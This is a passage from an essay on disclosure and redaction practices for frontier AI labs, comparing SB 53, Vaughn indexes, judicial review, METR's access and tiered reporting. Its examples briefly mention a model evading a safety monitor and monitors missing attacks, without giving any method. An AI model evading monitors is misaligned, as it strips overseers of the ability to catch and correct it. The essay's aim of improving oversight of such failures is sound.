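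A lab can offer staff more protection than the law requires, but they have to know what it offers. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* found that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its whistleblowing policy. Publishing it was to OpenAI's credit, but a policy on reporting misconduct doesn't necessarily tell an engineer how to respond when an evaluator asks an awkward question.

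### Checking a redaction

SB 53 lets a lab redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The lab must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and it must keep the full text for five years. These rules are a sensible minimum, because a lab can't redact something merely to avoid embarrassment, and the attorney general could later compare the original with the justification. But the statute doesn't require anyone outside the lab to look at the original, so readers may never learn more about a redaction than a stated reason such as "trade secret".

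American agencies have had to justify withholding documents in more detail since 1973, when a federal appeals court decided *Vaughn v. Rosen*. Robert Vaughn, a law professor, had sued for the Civil Service Commission's evaluations of how other agencies managed their staff. The government claimed in general terms that the documents were exempt from disclosure. The court held that this was unfair, because Vaughn couldn't argue about documents he hadn't seen, and judges would have to search through them without his help. It required the government to justify its claims in detail and provide an index matching each one to a particular part of the documents.

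A lab could write the same kind of index for a system card. One entry might read: "We withheld two paragraphs of Section 7, on how the model evaded a monitor, for security. The failure rate is on page 41. We will reconsider in March, when the new monitor is in use." Writing this would take a few minutes and would make a lab notice when it had no good reason for a redaction or had removed the failure rate along with the method.

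An index can still be misleading, so American judges may inspect the documents in private. Congress confirmed this power in 1974, after the Supreme Court restricted its use for classified records. A judge can order publication, which METR can't do at Anthropic. But the judge usually examines the documents without the other side present, may know little about machine learning, and gets involved only after somebody sues.

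| Method | Who sees what is withheld | What others learn | Who can order publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 redactions | The lab, and the state if it investigates | The type of redaction and a justification | Perhaps a court, if the attorney general sues |
| Vaughn index | The agency | What each withheld part is, and why it is exempt | A judge |
| Private inspection | A judge | The ruling | The judge |
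| Confidential report to government | Officials | Often only a summary, or nothing | Depends on the law |
| Anthropic's terms with METR | METR, except for categories that are off limits | METR's opinion of the redaction | Nobody outside Anthropic |

Unlike Vaughn, METR can often read the passage it is arguing about. The best arrangement would probably combine this access with a judge's power. A lab would propose its redactions with an index, and an assessor would read the full text. If they disagreed, someone whom neither of them pays would decide within a few weeks. That person should strongly favor secrecy for weapon recipes, because a mistake could be irreversible. For trade secrets, they should order the lab to disclose the risk if it can do so without revealing the method.

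### Telling the public's representatives

Some information will have to stay secret even from most assessors. Lazar says the powerful can explain such secrets to the community's representatives instead of to everyone. Democracies already do this with espionage, which legislators oversee in closed committees. Under a similar EU arrangement, labs send the AI Office their full reasons for accepting a model's risks.

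But the public can rely on representatives only if it knows what they are supposed to do. Google said it was taking part in the government's voluntary pre-release testing before Argon's wider release, but the White House hasn't published the framework for that testing. Outsiders can't check which dangers officials look for, what result would make them object, or whether a lab has to wait for their answer. If a tested model causes harm, voters won't know whether officials missed the danger, accepted it, or had no power to act on it.

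They are in much the same position as the people in Lazar's town with the secret litter constables. Officials may be testing models competently and with proper authority, but nobody outside can confirm it. Parts of the framework, such as tests involving nuclear weapons, could well need to stay classified. Its scope, the officials responsible and the consequences of a bad result don't seem to need to be. The White House Accord is public but doesn't help much, since it is one page long and doesn't say how independent evaluators should conduct their reviews.

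A confidential briefing in Washington also does little for people in other countries who are exposed to the same model, which is a reason to publish as much of the explanation as possible.

### Tiers or near-total openness

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al., 2024) proposes that labs report safety-critical information to governments, other developers and independent experts, and adapt what they share to each audience. For example, if a monitor misses a certain kind of attack, an assessor and a regulator might get the full method, other labs might get enough to test their own monitors, and the public might learn how often the monitor failed and whether the lab delayed a launch because of it.

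*AI 2040* proposes near-total transparency about AI research. If labs had to publish nearly all their research, few people would need to decide whether a redaction was honest, and a lab couldn't use trade secrecy to hide a design that made its models harder to monitor. Outside scientists could also examine much more of the kind of evidence that Cotra wants labs to publish. A tiered system, by contrast, leaves somebody in charge of deciding which information goes in which tier, and at present that is nearly always the lab.

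Near-total transparency has serious drawbacks. A paper on training models more cheaply helps careless developers as much as careful ones, and the lab can't take it back once it's published. Companies might also spend less on research that competitors could immediately copy. Even a very open system would need exceptions for weapon recipes and unrepaired software flaws, so there would still be disputes over what to redact, though fewer of them.

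How much labs should disclose depends largely on whether they are still racing. A lab that published its training methods alone would give its rivals an advantage and learn nothing about their methods. If governments imposed the same rule on every frontier lab, perhaps as part of an agreement to slow development, openness would help each lab check that the others were complying. Until then, tiered disclosure is more practical, provided information reaches more people over time. For example, a weakness that only METR and a regulator know about in January could be shared with every lab by March and included in a public report by June, once the affected lab has fixed it.
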